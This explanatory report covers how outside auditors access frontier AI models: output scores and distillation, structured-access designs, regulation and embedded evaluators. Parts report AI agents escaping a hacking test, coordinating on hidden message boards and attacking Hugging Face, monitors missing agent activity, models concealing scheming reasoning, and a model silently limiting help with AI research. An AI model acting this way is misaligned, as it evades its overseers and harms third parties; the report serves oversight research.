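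Giving the public scores would still make distillation a somewhat worse problem. Companies detect distillation campaigns largely by their volume. A student model that learned more from each request would need fewer requests, so its developer could more easily avoid detection. Scores would also make Claude more useful as a grader, because the probabilities of the grades 1 to 10 give a finer reward than one sampled grade. These are reasons not to give every customer full lists of scores, but they hardly apply to a few auditors whose identities the company knows and whose requests it can count.

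### Defences that reduce the value of scores

A provider can weaken the scores instead of removing them. Each method hides some things and costs auditors others.

| Change | What it mainly hides | What auditors lose |
|---|---|---|
| Listing only the top 20 tokens | traces of earlier text among improbable tokens | the probabilities of rare tokens |
| Rounding to one decimal place | the number format | small changes in a single probability |
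| Adding random noise | the number format and, with enough noise, the width | precision, or the cost of extra requests |
| Refusing logit bias together with scores | the cheap route from a short list to the full one | fast measurement of rare tokens |

These changes do little to prevent distillation. The top 20 tokens usually hold most of the probability, and rounding a log-probability to one decimal place changes the probability by at most about 5%, which would barely affect the training of a student model.

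Rounding also fails to hide whether a long text was in the training data. In the OLMo study, one exposure to a document raised its log-probability by about 0.022 per token. Rounding to one decimal place adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.029 to each token's log-probability, but if the errors are independent, their average over 1,000 tokens has a standard deviation of only 0.0009. Random noise averages out in the same way when an auditor or attacker repeats a request. The provider can prevent this by always adding the same noise to the same request, but the auditor or attacker can then vary the prompt slightly to get new noise.

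Rate limits hinder honest auditors more than organised distillers. Suppose a provider allows 1,000 requests per account per day. An auditor with one account who needs a million replies to measure a rare behaviour would need almost three years. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, which could send 20 million requests a day under the same limit.

Identity checks make such networks more expensive to run. In 2025, OpenAI introduced a check for organisations that requires a government-issued ID, and each ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days. An analyst told IT Brew (2025) that this was a "baby step". The company also learns from the check who is testing its model.

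Withholding scores can make an auditor look like a distiller. Without scores, the auditor has to send the same narrow prompt thousands of times, and Anthropic lists high volume, repetitive structure and a narrow focus as the hallmarks of an attack. According to Semafor, OpenAI's warning signs include users who score the model's responses or try to extract its reasoning, both of which are ordinary parts of an audit. Anthropic puts its classifier's false-positive rate below 0.1%, but that figure covers all traffic, and the rate for audits could be much higher. The new rule on editing conversations also hinders audits, because an auditor who wants to know whether one early message led an agent to a bad decision would naturally delete that message and run the rest again.

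The defences that damage an audit most are those that silently make the answers worse. Google says its defences can degrade the performance of student models. Willison (2026) pointed out that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it limited the model's help with developing other language models and didn't tell users when this happened. An auditor measuring Fable 5's skill at AI research could have mistaken the safeguard's effect for a weakness of the model. Within days, Anthropic apologised in a statement quoted by Willison, calling the invisible safeguards "the wrong tradeoff".

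### Borrowing another model's scores

An auditor without scores can ask a model how confident it is, or repeat a request and see how often the answer changes. Both methods work poorly on some AI agents, which act by sending commands to other software. *Proxy Confidence* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026) studied two closed models that repeated exactly the same command in 94% to 96% of cases, which left almost no variation to measure.

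Their alternative is to give the agent's instructions and proposed action to a second model, a surrogate, whose weights are public. The surrogate can score the action in several ways. In the simplest, the auditor asks it whether the action is correct and compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Another calculates how much the user's request raises the probability of the details in the action:

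ln p(details | instructions and request) − ln p(details | instructions without the request)

Suppose a customer asks for a $40 refund and the agent issues $400. The request should make "40" much more probable under the surrogate, but not "400". Subtracting the second term corrects for values, such as a default setting, that are probable whatever the user asked for.

On the two repetitive models, this measure ranked correct actions above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.77, compared with 0.57 to 0.62 for repeating the request. For two open-weight models whose commands varied more, repeating the request did as well as the surrogate. The surrogate's yes-or-no verdict was better than the agent's own stated confidence by an average of only 0.022 across five datasets. The gap was much wider on hard programming problems (0.825 against 0.598), but that test had only 139 problems and used a large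 surrogate.

One of the comparisons is also good evidence for the value of scores in general. Zhao and colleagues measured the same surrogate's confidence in two ways, as a written number from 0 to 100 and as the log-probability of its verdict. The log-probability was better by 0.09 to 0.18 on five of six datasets. Since the model was the same in both cases, the written number must have left out something the model had computed.

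The surrogate's verdict was close to guessing (0.517) when the user had left out a detail that the command required. The raw probability of a command can also be higher for a wrong command than for a correct one, because the wrong command may contain a more common value. Zhao and colleagues therefore check the direction of each measure on labelled examples before using it, and limit their claims to actions that someone could judge by reading them. If the surrogate has no record that a customer has already had a refund, its scores can't reveal that a second one is a mistake.

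The larger limitation for an auditor is that the scores describe the surrogate rather than the original model. Suppose two agents both issue the $400 refund, one with a probability of 99% and the other 1%. The surrogate receives the same instructions and the same action, so it gives both agents the same score. It can help catch a bad action that has already appeared in the text, but it can't estimate how often the original model would take that action. It also can't show what the original was trained on, how wide it is or whether the provider has replaced it. If the two models learned the same mistake from similar data, the surrogate's scores may not flag it.

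### Designs for structured access

Auditors need some arrangement with the developer to learn about the original model. Structured access lets them study a model in specified ways without getting a copy.

| Design | What the auditor can compute | What the developer reveals | Can the developer see the tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research API for vetted users | anything that depends on scores | the scores | yes |
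| Auditor's code on the developer's machines | anything the developer approves, including gradients | the approved results | yes |
| Secure room | anything the room's software allows | whatever the auditor sees there | usually |
| Secure hardware | whatever program both sides agreed on | the program's result | no, if the hardware works |
| Cryptographic proof | nothing directly, but the auditor can check the developer's result | the result and a code that commits it to certain weights | yes, in the usual form |

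A research API is the easiest option to build, because it is an ordinary API that returns more of the scores. The developer can also limit what it leaks. A cap of 1,000 lists of scores, for example, would hide a width of 4,096, but each generated token produces one list, so a single long reply could use up the whole allowance. For many audits, a better option is to return scores only for a fixed set of 100 tokens, such as "yes", "no" and the letters A to D. This is enough for multiple-choice tests, bias tests and the lie detectors that ask yes-or-no questions. A table with 100 columns can't have a rank above 100, so it reveals almost nothing about the width, however many prompts the auditor sends. The set has to stay the same, or an auditor could repeat the prompts with new tokens and join the tables.

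OpenAI approved Carlini and colleagues' study of its models, and the researchers deleted the data afterwards. This came close to vetted research access, but the approval covered one study through the existing API and included no extra scores.

Auditors can learn much more by sending code to run on the developer's machines. They could train a probe on hidden states or use gradients to search for bad inputs, and the developer would return only the results. Casper and colleagues' "de facto white-box" access could work this way. The developer has to make sure that the results don't leak the model's weights, and limiting the size of the results does this well. Toner puts the weights of a leading model at several terabytes, and if each job can return one megabyte, copying one terabyte would take a million jobs. A size limit doesn't protect design secrets, which Toner notes can fit in one sentence.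 The developer therefore has to read the code and the results, which takes staff time and gives it a chance to block an embarrassing finding. The auditor has to trust that the code ran on the right model.

Such systems exist outside language models. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes software from the non-profit OpenMined that let outside researchers study social media companies' recommendation algorithms without seeing the underlying data.

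In a secure room, the auditor works on the developer's premises and can't take files out. Toner suggests a version of this for sensitive information, with the auditor under a non-disclosure agreement. The auditor can follow up a surprising result without waiting for the company to approve another job. But people remember what they see, and Toner observes that researchers often carry trade secrets in their heads from one company to another. Evaluators have done confidential work on frontier models, including METR's October 2026 assessment at Anthropic. Embedded evaluators go further and work inside a company much as its employees do.

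The secure hardware that can certify which model a service runs can also replace some of this trust. The developer loads the encrypted model, the auditor loads the encrypted tests, and the hardware releases only the result of a program that both sides approved. For a frontier model, many chips would have to be certified together. Beers and Toner describe a proof-of-concept trial with the UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, that aimed at evaluating frontier models, but the method is still some way from being used for a full audit.

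To use a cryptographic proof, the developer first publishes a short code that commits it to one set of weights. It then runs the test and produces a proof that, for example, those weights give a set of documents an average log-probability of −0.71 per token. The auditor can check the proof without learning the weights. Such proofs are slow even for models far smaller than the leading ones. At five minutes each, proving 30,000 replies one after another would take more than 100 days. For now, proofs are more realistic for verifying a few important numbers than for an open-ended search for problems.

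### Hiding the tests as well

Most of these designs protect the developer from the auditor. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Position: Ensuring Mutual Privacy Is Necessary for Effective External Evaluation of Proprietary AI Systems* that auditors need protection too, and that current arrangements are especially poor at providing it.

The main example is a test whose questions must stay secret. Once an auditor sends the questions to a developer's servers, the developer could contaminate the test by training its next model on them, either deliberately or because they ended up in a large collection of user data. The developer could also recognise the questions and answer them with a more careful version of the model. Some tests are themselves dangerous, since a good question about making a weapon may contain part of the answer.

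Auditors usually deal with this by writing new questions for every audit and treating the old ones as public. That works for school-style questions, but it is expensive for tests that take experts months to build, and it makes results from different years hard to compare. Secure hardware avoids the problem because neither side sees what the other has loaded. Ordinary cryptographic proofs don't solve it, because the developer needs the questions to run the model on them. Other cryptographic methods can compute on inputs that both sides keep encrypted, but they are even slower.

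Mutual privacy conflicts with how companies now catch distillers, which is by looking for patterns in their requests. If a company can't read an auditor's prompts, it can't tell whether the auditor is testing the model or collecting its reasoning. Limiting what the auditor gets back would largely solve this. Someone who can send a million secret prompts but receives only an average score, or the share of replies that a program classified as dangerous, has very little to train a student model on. However, the auditor then can't read the replies, and many of the most useful audit findings have come from someone reading a strange reply and asking what caused it.

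## What access do outside evaluators get, and what do laws and companies promise?

Research APIs, secure rooms and certified hardware could give outsiders more than text, but only if a developer chooses to offer them. People disagree about how much access an auditor needs. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that audits are not rigorous enough when the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs.

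Critics of audits that rely only on a model's inputs and outputs have made five complaints. A model accepts far too many inputs to test them all, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter and can miss backdoors and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). The auditor can't study a safety filter separately from the model behind it. A developer that knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. Explanations drawn from inputs and outputs are often wrong. The findings also give engineers little help in repairing the model.

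Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms professionally, rejected all five points in the 2024 mathbabe blog post *Black box auditing is fine*. O'Neil uses all the available historical data instead of guessing at inputs, and that data shows how a system treated real people. O'Neil thinks an audit should establish whether something is going wrong, such as Black patients getting worse treatment, and leave engineers to find the cause. O'Neil also argues that an auditor paid to fix faults would have an incentive to find fixable ones. O'Neil doesn't care how a system reasons if it consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests.

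The two positions differ less than they seem to. O'Neil's historical data comes from the companies that run the algorithms, sometimes because a regulator insists on it. Casper and colleagues would probably count much of that data as outside-the-box access, since it describes how a company used its system.

### What the audit has to establish

They also have different claims in mind. With good records, an auditor can determine whether a hospital's algorithm gave Black patients less care than equally sick white patients last year. But whether a new chatbot will ever help someone make a nerve agent depends on how it responds to prompts that nobody has written yet, and before release there are no historical records to consult.

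| What the audit must establish | Access that could support it | What scores add |
|---|---|---|
| A hiring tool rejected more women than equally qualified men last year | records of its decisions | little |
| Changing the name on an application changes the decision | text or scores | far fewer requests |
| A model gives one exact dangerous reply less than once in 10,000 tries | text or scores | one pass instead of about 30,000 replies |
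| A model could not help with a weapon even without its safeguards | a version that doesn't refuse, and fine-tuning | little |
| A developer would notice if its own AI agents misbehaved | monitoring systems, logs and staff | almost nothing |

O'Neil's position works well for harms that have already happened to identifiable people. It is weaker for future harms, because a model that passes every test today may become biased after an update, as one of the two loan networks would. O'Neil's answer, in a comment under the post, is constant monitoring. That works for discrimination in lending, where an auditor can catch the fault after some weeks and the bank can compensate people, but it works badly for a fault that does all its damage the first time.

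Casper and colleagues are right that auditors need more than a model's text to support the strongest claims, but deeper access doesn't guarantee an answer. In the experiments that compared levels of access, good tools that used only text sometimes did better than tools that read hidden states.

### Two scales of access

Two papers from January 2026 propose standards based on these distinctions. Charnock and colleagues define three access levels, AL1 to AL3, for tests of dangerous capabilities. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, for audits of whole companies.

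| Level | Scores | Other access to the model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | none | text from several versions, with the reasoning | at least 20 business days |
| AL2 | log-probabilities | fine-tuning and control over sampling | at least 20 business days |
| AL3 | full logits | hidden states and gradients | more than 20 business days |
| AAL-1 | logits | text from several versions, with the reasoning | a few weeks to a few months |
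| AAL-2 | logits | grey-box access to the main systems | months |
| AAL-3 | logits | weights of all models | several years |
| AAL-4 | logits | weights, plus checks on the hardware | continuous |

Brundage and colleagues include logits, the model's raw output scores, in the least demanding audit, while Charnock and colleagues put full logits in the highest level of access, alongside gradients. The lower placement seems more sensible for an auditor under contract, because full logits reveal the model's width and much of its last layer, but not the layers before it.

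Charnock and colleagues would give evaluators log-probabilities because these reduce the random variation in results, so an evaluator who gets only a few days could reach a firm conclusion from fewer samples. They also argue that evaluators can interpret a company's results better if they control how the model samples its tokens, citing a 2023 study by Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager of the access that researchers need. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all offered some of this control, but OpenAI and Anthropic have since restricted it on their newest models. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for the leading companies.

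An access level describes what the evaluator receives, and an assurance level describes how far a reader can trust the conclusion. At AAL-1, auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it, so they could miss abilities that take skill to bring out, systems the company hasn't mentioned, and deliberate concealment. At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, and they check that the model they tested is the one the public gets. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They estimate, very roughly, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1 and $1 million or more at AAL-2. AAL-3 looks very difficult today, and AAL-4 looks infeasible.

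Their warning about "abstraction errors" applies to every audit based on output scores. An auditor's correct conclusions about one model may not hold for the company as a whole, which also has unreleased models, customer-specific versions and internal tools with wider permissions. An auditor can't learn about these from the public model's logits, even a perfect set.

### What evaluators have received

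Practice has lagged behind both scales. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators had only an ordinary user's access as of December 2025. Companies set the terms in confidential contracts, and evaluators depended on the companies' goodwill. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The best-connected evaluators got more access, though apparently not to scores. For its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) lists access to the final model, a version without safeguards, the model's unedited reasoning and written answers to a questionnaire. The list does not include log-probabilities, so METR had less access to scores than Brundage and colleagues expect at their lowest level. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post.

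Some gaps in what evaluators could check were unrelated to depth of access. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, many of its checks against underestimating the model's abilities relied on assurances from OpenAI, for example that METR hadn't missed a better way to draw those abilities out. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute could not verify GPT-5.5's final safeguards. OpenAI said its own tests had shown that they worked. The institute needed to test the final version, so scores from an earlier one would not have helped.

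### What the rules require

The EU AI Act gives its strongest right of access to a regulator. Under Article 92, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do so if a developer hasn't supplied enough information to show compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can request access through an API or other suitable technical means, including the source code. Article 92 doesn't mention scores, hidden states or weights, although other suitable technical means could include all three. Google lobbied against source code access in 2021, claiming that there would always be better ways to check a system, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

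Outside evaluators get their main support from the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. Charnock and colleagues set out its terms:

- After release, signatories must give external evaluators access to versions with the fewest safety measures, along with the models' reasoning.
- Evaluation teams should have at least 20 business days for most tests.
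- Where appropriate for the risk and the test, they should also get the system prompt, training data and past results.

The Code requires "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means. It offers three standards: best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues interpret these as corresponding to AL1, AL2 and AL3, which would make log-probabilities part of the state of the art. But none of the provisions they cite mentions scores, and they support the state-of-the-art label by pointing out that OpenAI offered log-probabilities in 2023.

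Companies can weaken a standard that is based on what they already do. If every leading developer stops returning scores, a developer can argue that access without scores has become best practice. Practice can also fall well short of the one number the Code gives, as it did when evaluators had a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

American state laws focus on what developers must report. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule (quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a 2026 paper by Charnock, Williams and colleagues for the research organisation GovAI). The developers write these assessments themselves. SB 53 also requires large developers to disclose how they use outside assessors,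 but it doesn't require them to use any.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large developers to hire a third party every year for an independent audit of whether they comply with the law's rules on safety frameworks. The clauses quoted in the GovAI paper don't specify what access to the models this auditor must have. An auditor could plausibly do much of the work from documents and interviews, without access to logits.

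### The Hugging Face investigation

In 2026, the argument shifted from models to the companies that run them. In March, METR piloted the first embedded assessment of an AI developer. One METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents. The GovAI paper lists several of the faults this exposed. Changing one software setting made the system mislabel an agent's activity, so the monitors were much less likely to check it. The monitors also missed the activity of agents started by other agents. An outsider could not have found either fault from logits alone, even with every logit from every Claude model.

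In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), appeared on 26 August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

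The investigators had unusually good access in some ways. They read from a set of about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, had a copy of the agents' message board and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. OpenAI had planned for two days on site but invited them back twice, for a total of six days. Until the last visit, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. The final set came from a broader search for agents that had used the message board, and it covered a little over 90% of the activity there.

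The investigation also had serious limits. OpenAI chose the dates it covered, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the agents' earlier use of hidden message boards in training and their later break-in to more of OpenAI's own systems. The agreement covered seven questions about what the agents did and why, but excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how the behaviour arose in training and whether the planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a broad description of the scope and terms, though the investigators say that any removal important to their conclusions is disclosed in the text.

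Wijk and colleagues also could not query the main model. OpenAI said it had shut the model down and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. A transcript shows only what an agent did in one run. Even text-only access would have let the investigators restart the model from the moment an agent discovered the message board, change one detail and count how often the agent still joined in. Seeing the model's output scores as well would have let them skip few of those runs.

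The three investigators also had far more material than they could read themselves. They spent roughly $400,000 of free API credits on AI agents that did much of the reading, and the agents made errors that the investigators didn't catch for some time. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that the researchers think better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

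### The September pledges

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators permanently. The evaluators would have desks, company laptops and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised outside evaluators employee-like access on 12 September, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

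Six days after Altman's pledge, an open letter set out what would make such arrangements credible. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. It has five conditions:

1. Evaluators must be independent of the company, keep control of what they write and take no payment that depends on their findings.
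2. Each company should host several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access. Companies may remove material only for a limited time, and only to protect interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
4. Companies must not retaliate against unwelcome findings, and evaluators need funding that would survive them.
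5. Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable work.

In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which GovAI published on 21 September, Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with three subjects: how a company monitors its own agents, what it prevents them from doing, and whether its models are aligned. They want evaluators to be present at the company continuously and to publish detailed reports at least every quarter. A company that refuses a request for information should give the evaluators a specific reason. A named senior employee should be accountable for the company's response, and serious unresolved problems should go to the board or another oversight body.

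The practice of placing outside inspectors inside companies comes from older industries. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at every plant, and bank examiners work continuously inside the largest American banks. These inspectors have legal authority, whereas an AI company that pledges access can still decide what its pledge means.

The section on alignment has the best argument for testing more than the finished model. A tendency to scheme can grow during training and then become hidden, for instance because the model learns to describe its reasoning in innocent terms. Evaluators could see the change by testing versions saved during training. In one training run of OpenAI's o3, the share of cases in which the model mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. An auditor with only the released model's scores would have no earlier scores to compare them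 with.

### OpenAI's November agreements

OpenAI signed its first agreements on 16 November, with four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's September pledge. OpenAI promises access to "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, as each assessment requires. It presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

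Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether tough tests bring out such behaviour, whether it has occurred in internal use and whether OpenAI would detect the reasoning behind it. In the first stage, Apollo will get unreleased models, versions saved during training, relevant training data and monitoring records.

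METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within it. Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings, will analyse hidden states to help monitor and debug training. Transluce, the fourth partner, is a research organisation that builds tools for examining AI systems. The terms Mowshowitz quotes don't mention output scores, though Goodfire's work needs deeper access than scores provide.

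Some terms fit poorly with the forum's letter. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, which is a useful protection, but readers would learn only that something is missing. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

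### The case against relying on insiders

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states one objection in its title, and the Hugging Face investigation shows why it matters. The investigators had over a million message board entries, but much of what they concluded depended on AI agents whose work they could only spot-check. Access also has to cover the right activity. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal activity, but its monitors of agents' reasoning did not run on the hacking tests from which the agents escaped. An evaluator who checked only the 0.1% figure would have found it accurate and missed the danger. Apollo named four claims in advance, which is a good safeguard because readers can later check which of them the evidence supports.

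Wijk and colleagues support the worry about independence from their own experience. They write that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions. They stand by their conclusions, and METR took no payment apart from the credits. They deserve credit for disclosing the pressure, but it will grow when evaluators share an office with a company for years. The GovAI paper suggests having colleagues who are not embedded review the findings. A firmer rule in banking bars certain senior examiners, for one year, from paid work for a bank they supervised. Financial dependence is a separate problem, and Brundage and colleagues point to Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors rely on a few large clients.

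Embedding a few evaluators inside companies could also crowd out the many who work outside. The GovAI paper says evaluation organisations may have to take staff away from pre-release testing and research, because so few groups can do embedded work. The forum's letter says embedding should add to wider access for independent researchers, not replace it. So far there is little sign that embedding has reduced public access, since most of the leading closed models had stopped returning scores before the September pledges. The greater risk is that a company with four respected assessors inside will feel less pressure to make scores available again.

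### What scores would add for everyone else

For the much larger group of academics, journalists and civil society organisations that have only an API, scores would mainly make ordinary tests cheaper. Suppose a researcher suspects that changing the name on a job application raises a model's chance of answering "reject" from 30% to 31%. With text alone, the number of replies needed for each version is about

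n = 7.85 × [0.30 × 0.70 + 0.31 × 0.69] / 0.01² ≈ 33,000

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the model answers in one token and the API returns that token's probability, the researcher needs one request for each version, plus a few repeats to measure numerical noise. A student could then afford to test 1,000 different applications.

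Outsiders could also spend a few cents a year monitoring a model for unannounced changes, or ask it "Did you respond truthfully?" and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Scores for a short, fixed list of tokens would be enough for all of this, but not for testing what a model was trained on.

The benefit would be smallest for models that reason before they answer, which are the ones that matter most. Researchers studying those models might gain more from versions that don't change during a study, control over the temperature, and permission to run repetitive tests without the company treating them as distillers. No API access would have shown an outsider what OpenAI's agents were doing in July, because those agents were running inside the company.
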